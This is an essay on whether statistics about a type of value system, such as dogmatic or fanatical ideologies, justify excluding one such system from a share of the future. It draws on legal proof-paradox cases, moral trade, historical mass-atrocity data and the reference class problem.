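# Excluding a value system on statistical evidence about its type

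## What is naked statistical evidence, and how could it count against a value system?

Naked statistical evidence supports a claim about a single case solely by showing how common some feature is in a group the case belongs to. If one company runs most of the buses in a town, that fact is naked statistical evidence that the company runs a particular bus there. Courts are usually reluctant to find against anyone on such evidence alone, even when it makes the claim quite probable. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether this reluctance makes sense.

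A similar question arises about value systems, which are the moral or ideological commitments a group or an agent holds about how to arrange the world. Suppose most value systems of a certain type have caused mass suffering once they held power. Someone might propose, for that reason alone, to exclude another system of the same type, which means denying it any share of resources or any say in arrangements that settle the long-term future. The question is whether a statistic about the type is a good enough reason.

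### The cases from law

In the best-known puzzle, from *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator, A, paid at the gate or climbed over the fence. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If a civil court needs only a probability above one half, the organizers can sue A for the admission money and win. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust to A, who has a 0.499 chance of having paid. He also pointed out that the same reasoning works against every other spectator, so the organizers could collect 1,000 admissions while agreeing that 499 people had already paid.

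The discomfort remains even when the margin is wide, as the blue bus case shows. In Tribe's version, from *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a blue bus negligently runs down the plaintiff, and she can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. In the version in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter on generalization in law, both sides agree about the negligence and the injury. They dispute only who owned the bus, and her only evidence on that point is the 80 percent figure. According to the chapter, the overwhelming majority of American courts would still find for the defendant.

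Tribe's example is based on a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1945. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run that included Main Street. The trial judge nevertheless directed a verdict for the company, which kept the case from the jury, and the higher court agreed with him. Private or chartered buses could also use the street, so the judges regarded the ownership of this one as conjecture. They allowed that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favored Smith's claim, but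 held that proof by a preponderance of the evidence requires the tribunal to actually believe the claim. They cited an earlier Massachusetts case, which said that even if more of this year's cars are colored than black, a court may not find on that basis that an undescribed car from this year is colored.

Tribe added the four-fifths figure himself, and he points out that Smith offered no percentages. He argued that the decision makes sense as a demand for individualized evidence, meaning evidence about the particular case, such as testimony or a record of conduct. (Writers disagree about what exactly qualifies.) He thought it would make no sense if the judges merely wanted a probability somewhat higher than one half, at least if they aimed to make as few mistakes as possible. On his reading, a plaintiff who can adequately explain why she has nothing more particular to offer may not need individualized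 evidence.

The criminal counterpart goes back to Nesson's *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979). In Harvard's *Prison Yard*, a version for students of evidence law, 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with one guard, who trips and knocks himself out. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, then comes out and mixes with the rest. The only witness stood too far away to tell anyone apart. A prosecutor indicts one of the 25, with no further evidence against him. The probability that he took part is 24/25, or 0.96, and students must decide whether the judge must acquit him without letting a jury deliberate.

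The exercise then adds testimony from a different prisoner, who says he was the one who hid in the shed. Many people who would have acquitted before are now willing to let a jury decide, although the testimony is self-serving and changes the probability only a little. In a passage that Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)* reprints, Nesson imagines a yard with only two prisoners, so that the chance of guilt starts at one half, and a prosecutor with some circumstantial evidence against the defendant. He observes that this case might well reach a jury, while the "starkly numerical" one at 0.96 would not.

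Some of these examples may be less puzzling than they look. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) argues that the rodeo and prison yard examples misdescribe how litigation works. A plaintiff or prosecutor has to allege a particular wrongful act and then prove that the defendant did it. The rodeo had 501 fraudulent entries, and the chance that A made any particular one is 1 in 1,000. Schauer concedes that this objection doesn't apply to the blue bus example, where the accident is fully specified and only the bus's owner is unknown.

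He also doubts that the law should always require a specified act. He imagines cameras recording a driver who covers 130 miles of a 65-mile-an-hour highway in 105 minutes. She averaged about 74 miles an hour, so she must have been speeding somewhere, though nobody can tell where. He suspects that most people would still let the prosecution go ahead. If he is right, the lack of a specified act cannot fully explain why the rodeo case troubles people.

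### Standards of proof and the paradox

A standard of proof is a rule about how strong the evidence must be before a court accepts a claim. Most civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities and which is usually read as a probability of just over one half. The result is all or nothing, so if Smith's injuries cost her $1,000, she gets the full amount at a probability of 0.51 and nothing at 0.49. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* connects this low threshold with the assumption that making an innocent defendant pay is about as regrettable as leaving a deserving plaintiff without compensation.

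Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Recent work on the proof paradox* (Ross 2020) suggests a threshold of about 0.9 or above for those who want to read this standard, too, as a probability. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* explains that the standard is meant to reduce the risk of convicting an innocent person. Lawyers have sometimes put a number on how much that risk matters. John Adams, defending soldiers after the Boston Massacre in 1770, thought it better for five guilty people to go unpunished than for one innocent person to suffer, and other lawyers have named higher numbers.

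In the blue bus case the probability is 0.8, well above the civil threshold of one half. In the prison yard case it is 0.96, above any criminal threshold near 0.9, and a larger yard would raise it further. Yet most people balk at a verdict against the company or the prisoner, even though courts accept eyewitness testimony that is less likely to be accurate. The proof paradox, as philosophers call it, is that statistical evidence can make a claim probable enough to meet the standard of proof and still seem insufficient for a verdict.

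This reluctance has exceptions. Tribe reports a Swedish parking case in which the police had noted the positions of the valves on two of a car's tires. The valves were in the same positions after the permitted hour, but the driver claimed that he had left and come back, and that the match was a coincidence. The court put the chance of such a coincidence at 1 in 144 and held that this left a reasonable doubt. It added that a match on all four tires, at 1 in 20,736, would have convinced it. (Both figures assume that wheels turn independently of one another, which Tribe calls dubious.) The same issue is more pressing with DNA evidence. A match with someone on file may be the only thing that links him to a crime, and the forensic scientist gives the court a statistical estimate, perhaps one chance in ten million of a mistake. According to Ross, legal systems have reached no consensus on how to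 treat such evidence.

Ross sorts responses by whether they let a court rely on bare statistics always, never or sometimes. He finds "always" implausible, since it would permit verdicts based on figures about race or sex, and thinks the real dispute is between "never" and "sometimes." According to Schauer, most scholars defend the courts, but for different reasons. Some argue that a base rate, the frequency of the feature in the group, lacks something that other evidence has. Others argue that it is unfair to judge one party by what others did.

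### Why anyone would divide the future

The legal puzzles bear on value systems only if somebody has a reason to give out shares of the future. The main reason in the literature is that rivals can each do better by sharing than by fighting. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. If both instead give their money to Oxfam, which they both support, each thinks the world is better for it, without either changing their mind about guns.

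Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to the long-term future. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most wild habitat is lost. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. If a complete victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. Under a compromise, the animal welfarists could remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, but keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side might value that arrangement at 60, and both would be certain to get it.

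The gain depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each side satisfies its most important concerns first and cares less about what remains. Tomasik gives a counterexample in which the value of a brain grows with the square of its size. An agent with that view prefers a 50 percent chance of getting all the matter, M, to a guaranteed half, because the gamble has an expected value of M²/2 and the guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², or M²/4. He thinks such agents are rare.

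Tomasik argues that each party's share should roughly match its chance of winning if the parties fought, and he accepts that this amounts to "might makes right." He recommends compromise even with factions whose goals one finds alarming. Under this rule, a large, cruel movement gets a larger share than a small, benign one. Ord notes that a moral trade is not guaranteed to make things better. Those who make the trade consider it an improvement, but outsiders may judge it worse. If one party intends to use its share to make others suffer, the victims have probably not agreed to the trade.

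So there is a case for some rule about who may take part, and exclusion is the harshest rule available. Timing makes the choice harder. Tomasik argues that the future is easiest to divide before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes to settle other stars. Afterward, it may be nearly impossible to check what a distant party does with its share, because nobody could stop it from destroying the inspectors. If this is right, the people who decide on shares would have to do so before they could see how any party uses one, and statistics about earlier movements might be much of their evidence.

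### The argument from type

An invented example shows how the reasoning would go. The Ashby Fellowship has about 3,000 members, who run some farms and a few schools. They follow a founding text that nobody may revise, and the text teaches that people who reject it deserve to suffer. In forty years no member has committed any violence in the Fellowship's name. It has never governed anyone except its own members. Now the representatives of many value systems meet to settle the long-term future, the Fellowship asks for a small share, and someone objects:

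1. The Fellowship's value system belongs to type T, the dogmatic systems with harsh doctrines about outsiders.
2. Most systems of type T that gained power caused mass suffering.
3. So the Fellowship's system would probably cause mass suffering if it gained power.
4. So it should have no share.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as an application of the legal puzzles, or replied to it in those terms. The literature on the proof paradox is about trials, and Ord and Tomasik write about the gains from trade and compromise. The four steps are therefore a reconstruction of how a person might reason, and the comparisons between the Fellowship and the rodeo, the bus and the prison yard have to be judged on their own merits. Relevant work may well exist under other headings, such as in writing on bans on extremist parties.

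Suppose, as an illustration and not a claim about the historical record, that eight in ten of the type T systems that gained power caused mass suffering. Type T is then the reference class, the group from which the objector takes a frequency and applies it to one member, and 0.8 is the base rate. If nothing else known about the Fellowship bears on the question, the probability that it would cause mass suffering, given that it gains power, is also 0.8. This is the same inference as in the blue bus case, with the same number. But the Fellowship has been peaceful for forty years, so the objector has to hold that this record is only weak evidence of what its members would do with power.

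The objector's move from "probably" to "no share" relies on an unstated premise, that a probability of 0.8 is high enough to justify exclusion. Setting that threshold, like setting a standard of proof in court, means weighing the mistake of excluding a system that would not have caused mass suffering against the mistake of including one that does. A threshold like the civil standard would exclude the Fellowship, but one near 0.9 would not. No choice of threshold removes the worry raised by the proof paradox, since the prison yard case troubles people even at a probability of 0.96.

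The word "power" is also imprecise. The systems in the objector's statistic presumably controlled governments. A share of the future could be much less than that, such as a region under outside supervision, or far more. The base rate applies only to the extent that holding a share resembles holding power in the cases behind the statistic.

Cohen's complaint about the 1,000 admissions has a close parallel here. If ten systems of type T are considered for a share and the objector cannot tell them apart, the argument excludes all ten, even though on the objector's own figure about two of them would have done no such harm. Schauer's point about specification applies less well. The objector cannot name the atrocity that the Fellowship would commit, but forecasts are rarely that detailed, and someone who wants to prevent mass suffering may not care what form it would take.

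The objector could also appeal to the condition that Tribe attached to the demand for individualized evidence. Smith might conceivably have found a passenger or another witness who noticed the name on the bus. No witness could describe how the Fellowship treats outsiders under its rule, because it has never ruled any, and the objector can offer that as an explanation for relying on the statistic. But this explanation covers only conduct in power, and does not excuse a failure to look at how the Fellowship's members run their schools or what happens to people who leave.

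## What does history show about destructive types of value system?

The objection to the Ashby Fellowship rests on the historical claim that most value systems of its type caused mass suffering once they gained power. The fullest recent case that a type of value system is dangerous is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus and co-authors posted in 2026 on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They define "ideological fanaticism" as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them," and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Their main examples are fascist ethno-nationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

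### The record since 1800

The authors found 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed 266 million people, and the ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 percent. The authors judge that fanaticism was among the most important causes of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

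They then sorted the deaths by the motives of those responsible, using only events that killed more than 500,000 people, which total 253 million deaths. Fanatical actors account for 174 million of these (69 percent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 percent), with about 15 percent in neither group. When the same deaths are sorted by type of government, totalitarian regimes account for 60 percent, authoritarian regimes for 30 percent and democracies for less than 3 percent.

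Fanaticism and totalitarianism overlap heavily, since totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths due to fanatics. The authors still think fanaticism is the more useful category, because the beliefs came before the regimes. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. If this is right, an observer could have seen the danger in their value systems before they controlled a state.

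These figures depend on many choices about what to count. The authors include only intentional killing, because they think it shows most clearly what people want for its own sake, and they expect such wants to matter more as technology gives people greater control over the world. So they count the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s, which they think Stalin deliberately made worse. They leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They also split the Second World War into three entries. They say that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight fanatical entries to seven.

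One critic called it circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. The reply was that people also kill intentionally for land, money or personal glory, as in two of the ten entries. That seems a fair answer, though selecting intentional killings still affects the totals.

No count of this kind is precise. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths in mass killings since the start of the twentieth century. The fanaticism essay says that it was not written by historians and that many of its classifications are uncertain. It expresses confidence only in the broad finding that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800. Only a large error would overturn that finding, because so much of the total comes from the Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion.

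Deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering. The authors estimate that North Korea's government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, yet most of the country's 26 million people live in misery. Someone concerned about mass suffering would therefore have to count some regimes that a list of mass killings leaves out.

### A survey on eternal punishment

The authors worry most about people who would want to create suffering as a punishment. To find out how common this attitude is, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analyzed the answers of the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met their other criteria. They asked whether people ought to build a hell, if none exists, where the wicked would suffer terribly forever. Two other questions were about wanting or creating a system for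 such punishment.

Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with one of these statements, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. On the hell question, 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all the conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

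There are good reasons not to take these percentages at face value, and most of them appear in the paper itself. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and those who take online surveys for money often rush. Some may have treated the question about hell merely as a chance to condemn evil people. The samples were also unrepresentative. Atheists and agnostics made up 39 percent of the American respondents from one recruiting service, but about 14 percent of those from another. The Pakistani data are the weakest, since only 13 percent of that sample met the criteria for inclusion. About half of the Pakistani respondents endorsed creating hell, but only 25 percent both endorsed it and chose "forever," and only 10.5 percent met every condition.

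Even if the percentages are roughly right, they describe what individuals say they want, which might never be carried out even if their value system were in power. The link with fanaticism is also weak. Support for creating hell correlated with several questions about fanatical attitudes at between 0.26 and 0.37. Even the highest correlation, when squared, accounts for only about a seventh (0.14) of the variation in people's rankings. China, which the authors describe as mostly atheist or agnostic, is among the countries with the higher rates. A rule that excluded religious fundamentalists would miss many of the people who gave the most alarming answers.

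### Whether fanatics should help decide

The authors then ask who should help settle the long-term future. Several writers have proposed a "long reflection," a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. Giving every living person an equal voice is a natural starting point, and the authors make the case for this. If there are moral truths to discover, a wide range of viewpoints makes it more likely that someone will find them. If there aren't, principles that survive criticism from many sides are at least more likely to be widely acceptable. Even if only a few participants arrive at the best view, they can trade with the others, much as Ord and Tomasik suggest.

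The authors doubt that these reasons extend to fanatics. Someone who is absolutely certain wants to lock in his present values and get rid of dissent, so including him makes moral discovery less likely. Trade also becomes difficult. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree on a society whose members are both blissful and wise, but no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Many fanatics see compromise as betrayal. In the discussion of the essay, Althaus adds that future disagreements may be less about practical matters, such as how to create jobs, and more about ultimate values. Value systems that leave no room for change or trade would then cause more trouble than they do now.

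Most of this argument relies on what fanatics believe and want, not on the death figures, so it would apply even to a movement that had never killed anyone, as long as the description fitted. It isn't clear that the description fits the Ashby Fellowship. The Fellowship has a text that nobody may revise and a harsh doctrine about outsiders, but its members have been peaceful for forty years. The authors themselves say that even the most hateful beliefs "remain inert" without a willingness to use violence.

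The essay does not call for full exclusion either. It points out that participation and influence come in degrees, and that a system of government could include many voices while restricting what anyone may do, for example with a universal law against inflicting extreme suffering. It warns that trying to disempower fanatics at any cost would itself risk conflict. So the essay supports being wary of fanatics when designing institutions, which is much less than the objector wants to do to the Fellowship.

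### Conquerors and anti-communists

Some readers doubted that ideology is the right thing to fear. One pointed to the Mongol conquests and asked whether abolishing fanaticism would have stopped Genghis Khan, who seems to have wanted an empire more than he hated anyone. The reply was that abolishing fanaticism might have prevented or softened eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. On this view, mere conquerors also have no reason to make anyone suffer forever, and are more open to trade and compromise than fanatics are. Some scholars think Genghis believed Heaven had chosen him to rule, but the reader found this weak evidence of fanaticism because the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant.

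The same reader suggested that an imbalance of power was the cause instead. The Mongols had an unusually effective way of fighting, and European colonizers had better weapons than the people they conquered. On this view, both would have attacked regardless of their beliefs. The reply was that the United States had an enormous military advantage from about 1990 to 2015, yet there were relatively few wars between states, so the values of whoever holds the power matter most. But one country over 25 years is weak evidence, and both explanations could be partly right. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines them in a model where groups commit atrocities to gain territory and a sense of "us" and "them" adds to the motive. In data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that mass atrocities are linked to religious, ethnic and political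 identity, and that religion has a stronger effect than ethnicity.

Another reader brought up Indonesia, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and one million people in 1965 and 1966 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. She argued that a worldview whose followers consider it rational and benevolent can also lead to mass killing. One of the essay's authors agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. When someone else replied that Marxists say much the same about Stalin, the author answered that liberal governments have to evade their own safeguards, such as courts and a free press, to commit such crimes, whereas concentrating power in one party and suppressing class enemies are central to Marxism-Leninism. Althaus agreed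 with a reader who warned liberals against assuming that they are safe from error.

The difference in structure may be real, but if the Indonesian killings are evidence that the killers were fanatics, then almost any ideological massacre will count as the work of fanatics. To test whether fanatical movements are more likely to kill, researchers have to classify the movements without looking at whether they killed.

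### The missing denominator

Even if every classification in the essay is correct, its figures give only the share of atrocities that involved fanatics. The objector needs the share of value systems of a given type that lead to atrocities. People often confuse these two kinds of statistic, but they can be very different. For example, very few men are murderers, even though most murderers are men.

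In symbols, let T mean that a value system in power belongs to the dangerous type, and D that it causes mass death. Counting backward from atrocities gives an estimate of P(T | D), the probability that a destructive system belongs to the type. Excluding a system because of its type requires P(D | T), the probability that a system of the type is destructive. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(D | T) = P(T | D) × P(D) / P(T)

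To get from one to the other, the objector must know what share of all the systems that have gained power are destructive, P(D), and what share are of the type, P(T).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 15 value systems have caused mass death after gaining power, and that 12 of them belonged to type T, which matches the essay's eight in ten. Suppose also that there are two possible histories, which differ only in how many type T systems gained power in total.

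| Type T systems that gained power | Type T systems that caused mass death | Type T's share of all destructive systems | Share of type T systems that were destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 80% | 60% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | 6% |

A list of atrocities would look the same in both histories, but the objector can say in only one of them that most systems of type T cause mass death. In the other, 188 of the 200 systems do not, so a rule that excluded all 200 would be wrong in 94 percent of cases.

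The rate for other value systems matters too. Three destructive systems in the example were not of type T. If 300 systems outside the type gained power, 1 percent of them caused mass death. Even in the history with 200 systems of type T, the rate for the type is 6 percent, six times as high. If only five systems outside the type gained power, their rate is 60 percent, the same as the rate for type T in the history with 20 systems, so belonging to the type would make no difference there. The reader's point about imbalances of power is strongest in this case. If almost anyone with overwhelming power over others abuses it, a high rate among fanatics may be only weak evidence about fanaticism.

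The 69 percent figure is even further from what the objector needs, because it is a share of deaths. The ten worst events killed about 18 million people each on average, while the other 106 killed about 800,000 each, so one very large atrocity affects the figure as much as twenty smaller ones. The severity of the worst cases is a reason for caution and could justify acting on a lower probability of harm, but it can't show how often systems of the type become destructive.

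Finding the true denominator would be hard. The authors estimate, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that between 500 million and one billion people alive today are ideological fanatics. If each of them counted as a case, the rate of mass killing would be tiny. But the objector's claim concerns systems that gained power, and the authors think that fanatical ideologies now clearly rule only three authoritarian states: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Past governments would add more cases, including the communist governments of Hungary, East Germany and Cuba, which were repressive but ruled for decades without killing on anything like the scale of Stalin or Mao.

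In the discussion, one of the essay's authors says that communism almost always led to disaster. The claim at least has the right form, since it starts with the type and describes what followed. But the author gives no count, and "disaster" can include poverty and repression as well as mass killing. A count would also require searching for movements that gained power in some town or province, treated outsiders tolerably and left little trace in the history books. A researcher who works backward from atrocities would miss them.

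### Studies that start before the killing

Research in political science comes closer to what the objector needs. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, whether or not mass killing followed. Genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) began in 35 of them, or 28 percent. She then looked for conditions that had been more common beforehand in those 35 cases than in the rest.

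One of these conditions was an exclusionary ideology, a belief system held by the ruling elite with some overriding purpose that justified persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. In her statistical model, such an ideology multiplied the odds that an upheaval would lead to genocide or politicide by about 2.5, other things being equal. In a hypothetical country where the risk without the ideology is 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. The ideology raises them to 2.5 to 4, which is a risk of about 38 percent. That is nearly double the original risk, but genocide or politicide is still less likely than not.

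Ideology was also only one of six factors in the model. The others were the extent of the political upheaval, an earlier genocide in the same country, autocratic government, an elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and low openness to trade. The six together sorted 74 percent of the cases correctly. Harff's model is the best evidence here that an ideology of roughly the objector's kind raises the risk of mass killing, but it also suggests that the risk depends heavily on the circumstances in which people with the ideology hold power. All of Harff's cases were countries already in a crisis, and the Fellowship might be in a very different situation if it received a share of the future through a peaceful agreement.

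Later researchers tried to forecast genocides outside the data used to build their models. In *Forecasting the Onset of Genocide and Politicide*, Goldsmith, Butcher, Semenovich and colleagues (2013) used data on countries around the world, including those not in crisis, and made a forecast for each year from 1988 to 2003 from earlier data alone. They correctly predicted about 91 percent of the 11 onsets in that period and about 79 percent of the country-years without one. Because country-years without an onset were far more common, and about a fifth of them produced false alarms, the great majority of warnings were wrong. Such a warning is still useful to a diplomat deciding which countries to watch, but it would be a poor reason to punish a country or permanently shut it out of something.

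### Locke, Bayle and the atheists

People have excluded others by type on much weaker evidence than this. In his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that governments should not impose a religion, and he was willing to extend civil rights to Jews, Muslims and pagans. But he refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought society depends on promises, contracts and oaths, and that these cannot bind someone who does not believe in God.

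Locke inferred from atheists' disbelief in God that they could not be trusted to keep their word. He gave no figures on how often they broke it. The inference must have seemed safe to many of his readers, at a time when courts relied on witnesses swearing before God.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, attacked this kind of reasoning in *Various Thoughts on the Occasion of a Comet* (1682), before Locke wrote his letter. He argued that people rarely live by their general principles, and that temperament, habit and the desire for a good reputation influence their actions far more. Many Christians, for example, sincerely believed in hell and still committed crimes. He concluded that a lack of belief need not make people behave badly, and that a society of atheists could keep order with laws and a sense of honor, as other societies did.

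Bayle also cited the lives of particular atheists. Epicurus, whom he counted among those who denied divine providence, had led a decent life. Bayle believed that Lucilio Vanini, an Italian philosopher executed in Toulouse in 1619, had died for his atheism when he could have saved himself by lying. In his later *Dictionary*, Bayle described Spinoza, whom he also considered an atheist, as honest and obliging.

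A few examples like these are enough to answer Locke, because he claimed that promises could not bind any atheist. They are much less effective against a claim about most members of a type, which allows for exceptions. The objector could admire Epicurus, Vanini and Spinoza and still believe that most atheists are dangerous. He could also point out that none of the three ever governed a country, just as the Ashby Fellowship has never governed outsiders.

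Two of the twentieth century's officially atheist governments, Stalin's and Mao's, were among the most murderous in history. But by then, millions of ordinary people without religious beliefs were keeping contracts and testifying in court. Someone using history to judge another atheist would reach very different conclusions depending on whether they looked at the record of atheists or of atheist governments.

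## Which type does a value system belong to?

Even if historians knew what share of the value systems of each type had caused mass suffering after gaining power, the objector would still have to decide which type to look up. The Ashby Fellowship belongs to many types, each may have a different rate, and nobody can tell from the rates alone which type to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

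The English logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both figures can be true, and his doctor can't tell from them whether to send him there.

The Fellowship's case is similar. Suppose its members follow a text that nobody may revise, and also worship a god, own almost nothing and vow never to bear arms. The table gives invented figures for 100 value systems that gained power, 40 of which caused mass suffering. Many of the 100 belong to more than one class.

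| Class | Systems that gained power | Systems that caused mass suffering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Dogmatic, with harsh doctrines about outsiders | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Ascetic | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Pacifist | 10 | 1 | 10% |

If the threshold for exclusion is one half, the Fellowship loses its share of the future if it is classed as dogmatic or ascetic, and keeps it if it is classed as religious or pacifist. The objector will cite the 80 percent and the Fellowship's representatives the 10 percent, and both figures are calculated correctly.

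The rates for dogmatic systems and pacifist systems also don't determine the rate for dogmatic pacifists. That rate would be 100 percent if the one destructive pacifist system were the only dogmatic pacifist system in the table, and zero if all the dogmatic pacifist systems had been peaceful.

### Does the problem come from treating probabilities as frequencies?

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. The classical interpretation divides the number of favorable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so somebody has to decide which outcomes to treat as equally possible. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a setup to produce an outcome, and that tendency depends on which features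 we include in the setup. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a class by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then one person can be 5 percent sure that the Fellowship would cause mass suffering and another 95 percent sure, and the theory gives no basis for deciding between them. If subjectivists also require beliefs to match the known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, likewise argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is working out which facts should constrain those beliefs.

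Hájek himself thinks that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A system has one probability of causing harm given that it is dogmatic, and another given that it is pacifist. If he is right, step 3 of the objector's argument, that the Fellowship would "probably" cause mass suffering, is incomplete until the objector says what the probability is conditional on.

### The smuggler's earlier trips

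The best-known legal case about reference classes concerns Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who lived in New Jersey and collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge. On December 10, 1991, customs officers stopped him at John F. Kennedy Airport as he returned from Lagos. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury convicted him of importing and possessing it.

Under federal guidelines, Shonubi's sentence depended on the total quantity of heroin, including any from related trips he hadn't been charged for. Judge Cardamone (1993) recounts in *United States v. Shonubi* that Shonubi's passport recorded five trips to Nigeria, but absences in his work records pointed to eight. He couldn't explain how he had paid for eight tickets, at $900 or more each, on a salary of $12,000. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that he had carried heroin on all eight trips.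 Weinstein multiplied the 427.4 grams seized by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The guideline range for the seized heroin alone was 78 to 97 months.

The appeals court agreed that Shonubi had made eight smuggling trips but said there was no proof of how much he had carried on the other seven. Cardamone wrote that the law required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony, and the court sent the case back.

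Weinstein then held an elaborate hearing, which Judge Newman (1997) describes in the second *United States v. Shonubi* appeal. Weinstein obtained records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers whom officers had arrested at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. They had carried an average of 432.1 grams each. The government's expert had a computer add up seven loads picked at random from the 117, and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75 percent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven earlier trips.

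A panel of experts appointed by the court instead assumed that Shonubi's first load had matched the smallest of the 117 and that his loads had grown from there. One of the experts had put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about having to swallow them, and decided that smugglers must learn to carry more with practice. The panel estimated a total of 1,930 or 1,479 grams for all eight trips, depending on how quickly he learned. If he had carried the average load of the 117 on each of the seven earlier trips, the total would have been about 3,450 grams. The guidelines set a higher offense level at 3,000 grams, so it mattered whether his early trips resembled those of smugglers in general or those of beginners.

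Weinstein settled on a quantity between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. He imposed the same 151 months, because the appeals court had also required him to increase the sentence for perjury. The appeals court overturned this sentence too. Newman accepted that the records of 117 other people might give some basis for an estimate, but the court had asked for evidence of what Shonubi himself had done.

Weinstein reasonably replied that even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, because a chemist had analyzed only four of the 103 balloons and multiplied their average weight by 103. Newman answered that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime of which the jury had convicted him, and that the balloons were his own. He also cited a distinction drawn by Michael Finkelstein, the defense's expert on statistics. The chemist had picked the four balloons at random, but the 117 smugglers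 were the ones who got caught, and people who carry more heroin may be easier to catch.

The government did not get a third chance, and Shonubi's final sentence was 97 months. In his last *United States v. Shonubi* opinion, Weinstein (1997) welcomed the shorter sentence but rejected the court's reason for it. He argued that the federal rules of evidence count as evidence anything that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, and have no special category of "specific" evidence.

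Finkelstein's distinction also applies to value systems. The systems in the objector's statistic are not a random sample of those that might receive a share of the future. Many of them seized power, and ruthless movements may be better at seizing it, so the 80 percent figure may be too high for a system that receives its share by agreement.

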